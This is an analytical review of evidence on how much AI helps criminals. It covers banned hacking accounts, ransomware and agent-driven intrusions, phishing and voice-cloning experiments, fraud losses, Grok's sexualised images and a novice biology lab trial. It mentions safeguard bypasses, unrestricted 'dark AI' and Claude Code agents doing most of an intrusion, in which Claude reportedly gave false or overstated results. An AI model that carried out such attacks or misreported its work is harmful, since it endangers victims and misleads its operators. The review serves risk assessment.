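In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger set of banned accounts, keeping those with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The sample is therefore not random, and it probably excludes people who asked a few vague questions and gave up.

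Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network).

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. The table below compares the two methods for three hypothetical accounts, with each component scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally.

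| Hypothetical account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless user who creates a dangerous exploit by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 0 |
| Expert attacker whom the model helps a little | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 60 | 7 |
| Novice attacker whom the model helps a lot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 60 | 7 |

Adding the scores keeps the first account visible, and Anthropic has good reason to want to know about it. But the total is a poor measure of uplift, because the expert and the novice get the same score even though the model did most of the work for one and very little for the other. It doesn't measure success either, because unused malware can still have a high potential impact.

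The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share could also have risen this much without a large change in behaviour, if about a quarter of the accounts would otherwise have scored just below the medium cut-off and each gained a few points.

Requests changed only modestly. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year. Requests for help finding user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues also say that more people with low or middling skill were using Claude during live intrusions. That would be the study's most direct evidence that weaker attackers were benefiting, but they give no figures.

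The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement one of the heaviest weights.

### Why skill predicted so little

Guru and colleagues also compared assessed technical skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other components (0.28 squared). They conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. The highest-risk users in their data stood out by using Claude for hands-on work inside a network.

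AI could weaken the link between skill and risk by doing the skilled work for people who can't. But errors in the skill ratings would weaken it too, and such errors are likely, because it is hard to tell from a chat log how much of the ability is the user's and how much is the model's. Suppose that real differences between people account for half of the variation in the skill ratings and 70% of the variation in the rest of the score. The usual correction gives a true correlation of

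$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.47$$

Selection may also distort the correlation, because the sample would often miss unskilled users who failed and skilled ones who disguised what they were doing. There is no figure from before AI for comparison. If the correlation used to be 0.6, a fall to 0.28 would suggest that AI had helped unskilled attackers catch up, but if it was always about 0.3, the study provides no evidence on whether they did.

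About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, yet people who used only the chatbot had similar risk scores to people who used agents. This is surprising because in experiments, agents have done far more than novices with chatbots. The same selection effect probably explains it. Anthropic could only score people whose activity was harmful enough to notice, and that group would seldom have included chatbot users who achieved little. People who used another company's model, or ran an open-weight model themselves, don't appear in the data at all.

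### The FortiGate attacker

Amazon had unusually good evidence of one attacker's ability, because the attacker left plans, notes and code on a server that anyone could open. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably seeking money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering an organisation's network, and some of them belonged to the same organisation.

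The attacker broke into about 15 devices a day through login pages that their owners had left open to the internet and protected only with weak passwords. None of the break-ins exploited a flaw in the devices. AI wrote the programs that sorted the stolen settings and passwords, and drew up step-by-step plans for moving further into the networks. The attacker once gave a model a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. The attacker later took the complete database of users' credentials at several organisations.

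Amazon rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium, and the notes support this with records of repeated failures against all but the easiest targets. The attacker couldn't compile an exploit or work out why one had failed, and had trouble adapting when a network didn't match the AI's plan. The attacker usually responded by moving on to another victim.

Without AI, the attacker could probably still have broken into some devices. Programs that look for login pages and try common passwords are old and easy to get, and the attacker knew how to run standard tools. Sorting the stolen data from hundreds of devices in five weeks would have been much harder. Amazon believes an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. The case is strong evidence that AI can greatly increase the number of victims a low-skilled attacker reaches. It also suggests that AI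 helped this attacker do more inside each network, but only where the defences were poor.

### Extortion and ransomware

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped choose what to steal and analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Anthropic said that such an operation would otherwise have needed a team. That claim is about labour, and it is consistent with the attacker being either a novice or a competent hacker.

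The same report has better evidence about a ransomware seller in Britain, who charged $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written or fixed the ransomware's most important parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. AI therefore seems to have enabled someone who couldn't write ransomware to sell it. The customers may have gained much less, because they could already get the leaked LockBit builder for free.

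In a similar case in 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used several chatbots to help him write a simple ransomware program. He hoped to make money from it, but police found no victims. He too could have downloaded a leaked ransomware builder, if he had known where to look. The chatbots helped him produce a program he couldn't have written alone, but they apparently didn't give him a way to get it onto anyone's computer.

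By July 2026, agents were taking over more of the attack chain. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, an attack in which one hacker used agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. An agent rewrote one exploit in 31 seconds and continued the attack. But the attack left the victim's data unrecoverable, which gave the victim little reason to pay. The model may also have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, in which case the hacker couldn't have collected a payment. An experienced gang would be less likely to make either mistake.

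A researcher at Sysdig, the company that investigated JadePuffer, told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to run the same kind of operation. The mistakes make this more believable, because they suggest that the attacker wasn't checking the agents' work closely. They also suggest that such a person might cause a lot of damage without earning anything.

### Teenage suspects in Japan

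Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT to write programs for attacking companies. In the first case, three boys aged 14 to 16 allegedly sold at least 2,500 fraudulent Rakuten Mobile phone contracts for about 7.5 million yen (roughly $50,000), according to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025). They used ChatGPT to help write the program that created the contracts with other people's login details. They got the login details elsewhere, and The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that police believe the boys bought more than three billion IDs and passwords.

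The program needed the passwords the boys had bought, which matters when judging how much AI helped them. Without ChatGPT, they would have had to write the program themselves or find someone else to write it, and they already knew where to buy illegal goods. AI probably made the crime easier and cheaper to organise, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it made the crime possible.

In a case with far more victims, a 17-year-old in Osaka allegedly used a program he had made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of customer data from the operator of the internet cafe chain Kaikatsu Club. He admitted the charges and told police that he enjoyed finding vulnerabilities, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He is therefore unlikely to be a complete beginner, though he may have no formal training. Police later arrested a second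 suspect, who was also in high school at the time of the attack and denies some of the allegations (Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026)).

In the third case, a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled about 46,000 accounts on the streaming service Bandai Channel, which had to suspend operations. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) says that he created the program used in the attack with help from ChatGPT. Police describe him as self-taught, according to Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco*.

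In these cases ChatGPT wrote or helped to write code, and the suspects chose the target and decided how to attack it. The attacks seem to have worked, but the suspects failed to hide their identities. Teenagers broke into large companies long before chatbots existed, so we can infer little about uplift from the suspects' ages alone. Without ChatGPT, a self-taught 15-year-old might have needed another year of practice to write the same program, or might have copied most of it from a forum that same week.

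### State-backed and established groups

The most heavily automated campaign in Anthropic's 2025 reports was run by people who could already hack. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

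This group scored 100, the maximum, in the study of banned accounts. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts with low scores. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group connected Claude to existing penetration testing tools, which let Claude go from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions. Designing such a system takes expertise. The group could presumably have attacked the same organisations by hand, but it would have needed more people or more time. Once ARTEX appeared, attackers could download such a framework instead of building one.

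Google's reports on its own and other companies' models also mostly concern established attackers. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was helping attackers research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster. By May, the group had found the first zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with AI (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed the second login check on a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password.

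There is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. Google also has high confidence that AI helped to discover the flaw, but the style of the code can't establish that, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. Google points out that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are better at spotting than traditional scanners. Either way, prominent criminals planned to use the exploit, so it is evidence of uplift for experts.

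Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A skilled person could do any one of these tasks, but few organisations would pay someone to do thousands of them.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up several AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Because the attacker broke in before building this system, the case is better evidence of what AI adds after a break-in than of whether it helps people achieve one.

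*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) presents the September findings as evidence that AI helps smaller attackers. Having few resources is different from having little skill, though. Two expert hackers without a budget are "lesser-resourced", and agents may help them more than they help a novice. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Cybersecurity Dive that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, investigators can no longer infer much about who carried out an attack from traces of AI in it.

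In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. Those traces might not matter to a thief who expects to finish within hours, though a patient spy might find them unacceptable.

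### What forum users said about AI

If AI were turning large numbers of novices into capable hackers, some of them would probably be talking about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for them on underground cybercrime forums. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. The full collection they drew from contains 100 million posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*.

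They read about 3,200 of these discussions closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to pick out about 2,600 that seemed to concern coding or hacking with AI. The random samples mattered because the model's selection alone would have suggested that forum users did far more coding with AI than they really did.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. Novices struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next, much like the weaker teams in Tang and colleagues' competition. Novices also had an easier option in the ready-made attack scripts that fill forums, many of them free. A novice with a working script gained little from a chatbot that might produce a broken one. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover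 a new flaw or to make malware meaningfully better.

Forum users were excited about "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards. Many asked for free access, but there was no significant evidence that novices succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Mainstream models' safeguards became harder to bypass after late 2024, and bypasses usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues think this extra effort discouraged novices, although it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Open-weight models were not an easy alternative, because they were slower and less useful and needed better hardware.

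Many novices went to the forums as much to belong to a group of hackers as to learn the skills, and a chatbot couldn't offer that sense of belonging.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026. Large numbers of forum users had begun using Claude for coding, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others finished a program with AI's help and then found they couldn't make money from it.

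These findings are the best available evidence on ordinary offenders, but they come from public forums. Someone who has found a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet, and a novice who gets everything from an agent may never join a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that a successful method would normally create a trade in guides, tools and support, and they found no such trade. That argument is reasonable for methods that are hard to use, but weaker for an agent that anyone can rent from an AI company, because a forum seller has less to add. When forum users asked for some kinds of automated bot, others told them to use the mainstream products.

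The forum research and the incident reports can also both be accurate, because most novices may fail with AI while a few succeed. Suppose 10,000 novices try to hack with AI and 1% of them become able to break into companies. Researchers who read the forums would see almost only failures, but investigators would face 100 new attackers. Company reports can't show how many novices try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes selected cases from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

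The 1% figure may change. The forum data end in July 2026, just before the first known attacks with ARTEX. Novices on the forums got stuck when they couldn't fix broken code, and an agent framework can now do much of that repair.

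## AI in fraud and sexual image abuse

Many of the novices on hacking forums could not get past broken code, but someone who wants to defraud a stranger or make a fake nude image of a classmate may not need any code. AI can do much of the work of persuading a fraud victim, and it does nearly all the work of making a fake nude, for which the user has to supply only a photo of the victim.

### Which parts of a fraud AI takes over

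Fraud has an attack chain too. The fraudster finds possible victims, contacts them, wins their trust and gets them to pay, then has to collect the money and move it before a bank or the police can freeze it. AI helps most with contacting and persuading victims. It writes fluently in languages the fraudster doesn't speak, adds personal details, imitates voices and faces, and keeps up long conversations.

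In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, which is mostly scripted text conversation. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

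Senior staff still took over to get the victim's money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work, and they also ran the money laundering. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked workers were still cheaper. Some other parts of the scams were already cheap, and one trafficking victim said that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200.

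Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a human and an AI, without telling them that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people did so for the AI and four for the human. The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the AI's advantage over a practised scammer could be much smaller. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than sending one's savings. The trial is better evidence that an AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week than that it can outperform a practised scammer.

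### Phishing experiments

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and "spear phishing" messages are tailored to the recipient. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that AI-written emails did better than generic ones but worse than emails people wrote using an established method. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that AI did as well as human experts. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on older people. The largest of these experiments, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), covered the staff of a German university.

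The table gives the share of people who clicked on the link.

| Study | Participants | Generic email | AI-written email | Email by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | – | 11% | – |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 4.1% | 10.0% (personalised) | 24.2% (personalised) |

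The 2024 tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference in click rates could have been almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The AI also wrote a separate email for each person, using what it found about them online, while the experts sent one email to their whole group. In a fourth group, which received AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited, 56% clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same experiment.

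In the German study, an expert who tailored each email did much better than the AI system. The expert, a senior researcher, spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, and 24% of those who received the emails clicked, compared with 10% for the AI system. The AI system used fairly small models on the researchers' own hardware, and better models might narrow the gap.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the phishing click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among people with information about them online. They say the rate nearly tripled compared with generic phishing, but most of their generic emails went to people without any information online, while all the personalised ones went to people with some. The 1.7 figure uses only the generic emails sent to people with information online, which had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%.

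The AI's greater advantage was speed. The expert needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, which produced 24 clicks. In that time the AI system could write about 930 emails for less than $30, which would produce about 93 clicks at a 10% click rate. The uplift is mostly in throughput. None of these experiments measured what a novice could do, because researchers who knew a lot about phishing built the AI systems.

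More personal detail can make AI-written emails more persuasive, but not always. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The participants knew that the emails were fake. The odds that they would say they'd open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. That would raise a 20% chance of saying yes to about 34%. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In the German study, the AI emails did worst with people who had the most information online, apparently because the AI paraphrased the extra material and lost the concrete details.

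The test on older people had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI emails work better than ordinary ones or whether older people are easier to deceive. The 11% is the share of people who clicked on at least one of up to three emails, while the success rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268).

A victim who clicks must also enter a password or approve a payment before the fraud succeeds, and a second login check or the bank may still stop it. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

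People who click only because an email is more convincing may also be more likely to stop at the next step of the scam. Suppose AI raises clicks from 4 to 10 per 100 emails, but the six extra people are half as likely as the other four to lose money. Clicks then rise by a factor of 2.5, but the number of victims rises by a factor of only 1.75.

### Imitated voices and faces

Voice cloning lets a fraudster sound like a particular person, such as a victim's grandchild or boss. In an experiment by Barrington and colleagues, summarised in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*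 (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard recordings of scam calls also often mistook real humans for AI because the voices sounded monotonous, so advice to listen for a robotic voice is of little use. These experiments don't show how many people would pay a scammer. A frightened grandparent may not be thinking about AI at all, but can still ask a question only the real grandchild could answer, or hang up and ring the grandchild.

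In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters who had imitated the faces of senior colleagues on a video call. They still needed bank accounts to receive the money, which the employee sent in 15 transfers to five accounts.

### AI's share of fraud losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints out of about a million. The table shows their share of the money lost.

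| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as posing as a boss to get a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

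Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a loved one in trouble. Scams that use cloned voices to fake family emergencies account for a tiny part of the reported losses, though they have had a lot of publicity.

AI's true share could be higher than 4.3%, because many victims can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. It could also be lower, since a complaint might mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams made little use of AI. Even a perfect count would not measure uplift, since some victims would have lost their money even if the fraudster had not used AI.

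The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, but it has the same problem. Both this estimate and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures. The group therefore seems to have scaled up both FBI figures equally to account for unreported losses, which adds no new evidence about AI.

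Losses reported to the FBI were already rising before chatbots became popular. They grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. They then grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. AI may have kept growth from slowing further, but the totals alone can't show whether it did.

Other official figures also leave it unclear whether new people have taken up fraud. People reported about $16 billion in fraud losses for 2025 to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, up about 25%. In Britain, losses from frauds that trick people into sending money rose by 19% to £576.4 million, as Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported. The banking association UK Finance said AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). That is plausible, but losses can also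 rise without new people taking up fraud.

Figures for 2026 are still sparse. Open Banking (2026), which covers British payments that apps make directly from bank accounts, reports that the value of fraud fell slightly in the first quarter but stayed above the previous year's level. The payment firms it cites said that fraud was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and was growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

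### Apps that make fake nude images

Making a convincing fake nude once took skill with photo-editing software. The first deepfake programs, in 2017, automated more of the editing but needed many pictures of the victim and a powerful computer. In June 2019, a developer released a program that needed only one photo of a clothed woman. He withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating, as copies of ARTEX later did. Websites and phone apps now run the software on their own servers, so the user only has to upload a photo. The software replaces the clothes with an invented body that fits the person's pose.

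The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of AI-generated non-consensual sexual images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. This gives a rough idea of demand, since some visitors would have made no images and others would have made many.

Surveys of young people come closer to measuring the harm. The child protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024. About 6% said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and 2% admitted making one of someone else. Both figures may be too low, because victims don't always find out and abusers have a reason to lie. The 2% is only about 24 people, too few to draw firm conclusions about how abusers typically behave. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims of sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

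### The wave of Grok images

Around the end of 2025, the AI company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a feature for editing images on the social network X. Users could alter photos of real people with a short written request, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). They no longer had to find a specialised app, and Grok posted the results publicly on X.

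The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about 3 million sexualised images in total.

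With a sample this large, the sampling error in the total is only about 30,000 images. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The nonprofit counted images of men and children as well as women, and included people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it also didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, or establish whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million images therefore can't be read as 3 million acts of abuse, and one victim may appear in many of them.

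The estimate for children is less precise. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives about 23,000 images, which corresponds to roughly 100 in the sample. From sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an image adds more error.

X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos.

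### Why image abuse needs fewer steps

Making a fake nude takes very few steps. Photos of the victim are usually easy to find, and editing them was the step that required skill. With an app that does the editing, someone who had no realistic way to make such an image can make one in minutes, which is a large capability uplift. Making the image can itself be the abuse, and sharing it with classmates takes no skill either. This is one reason some governments have moved to ban the apps themselves.

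A fraudster whose AI writes perfect messages still has to reach people who have money and get the money past their banks, which gives banks and police a chance to intervene. Once a sexual image has spread, however, a platform can delete the copies it finds but can't delete those on other people's phones.

Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of a victim, combines the two harms. A blackmailer with a fake nude no longer has to trick the victim into sending a real one, but still needs the victim to pay. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, most of which may not have involved AI. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and reported losses of about $1.3 million, an average of about $115 per report. These losses understate the harm, because a teenager who pays nothing may still have the images sent to everyone at school.

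## Experiments on biology with AI help

An app can make a fake nude from start to finish, but a chatbot's user still has to do any laboratory work by hand. That work often takes several weeks, and an early mistake may not show until much later. A model that answers biology questions very well may therefore add little to what a novice can do.

Researchers use "tacit knowledge" to mean the skill that written instructions leave out, such as deft handling of equipment and a sense of when something looks wrong. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people also learn by working alongside somebody experienced and failing many times.

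Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. It also argues that the simplest kind of misuse needs only the basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb. But that case involved chemistry rather than biology, and one success doesn't show how many people have tried and failed.

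### Early studies of planning

Most early studies tested planning on paper. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

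Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after tests that included a trial of this kind, the company couldn't rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released the model with stronger safeguards.

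None of these studies had participants carry out a plan. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory did give novices real laboratory work, but it had only ten participants.

### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew more biology than the average member of the public.

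Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions and couldn't ask anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

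The trial had five tasks. The three core ones resembled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a harmless virus. The table below shows how many people succeeded at each task.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
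| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The last row, the trial's main measure, shows no sign that AI helped. If AI had made no difference, at least four of the nine completions would have been in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance (P = 0.759).

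### What nine completions can show

So few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So if five people in a group of this size would finish without AI, anywhere from about 1 to 13 could finish with it.

The trial was this uncertain because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would very probably have detected. At the completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, or roughly nine or ten completions in the AI group instead of five.

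The nine completions also suggest that ability varied a lot. If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, the rates for the separate tasks would imply only two or three full completions across both groups. The same few people were probably good at everything, and participants also had to grow cells before they could start on the virus. An average completion rate may therefore be a poor guide to what an unusually capable novice can do.

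### Progress short of completion

AI seems to have helped people get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The results for these steps aren't independent, because a person who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this puts the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

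The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% with AI against 63% without).

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could do such a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data than counting the nine completions does. However, it depends on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results.

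The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect, even one that might matter a great deal if many people tried. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker might.

### Why AI didn't help more

Most forecasters had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners.

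Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, as one would expect if they needed to watch somebody do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

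But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat logs and notebooks from the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse. Before any lab work, participants had to choose which pieces to use and how to join them, which can be done on a computer and needs no manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many also requested wrong pieces, and the notebooks show that 31 of the 60 used the wrong pieces or method in their last attempt. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

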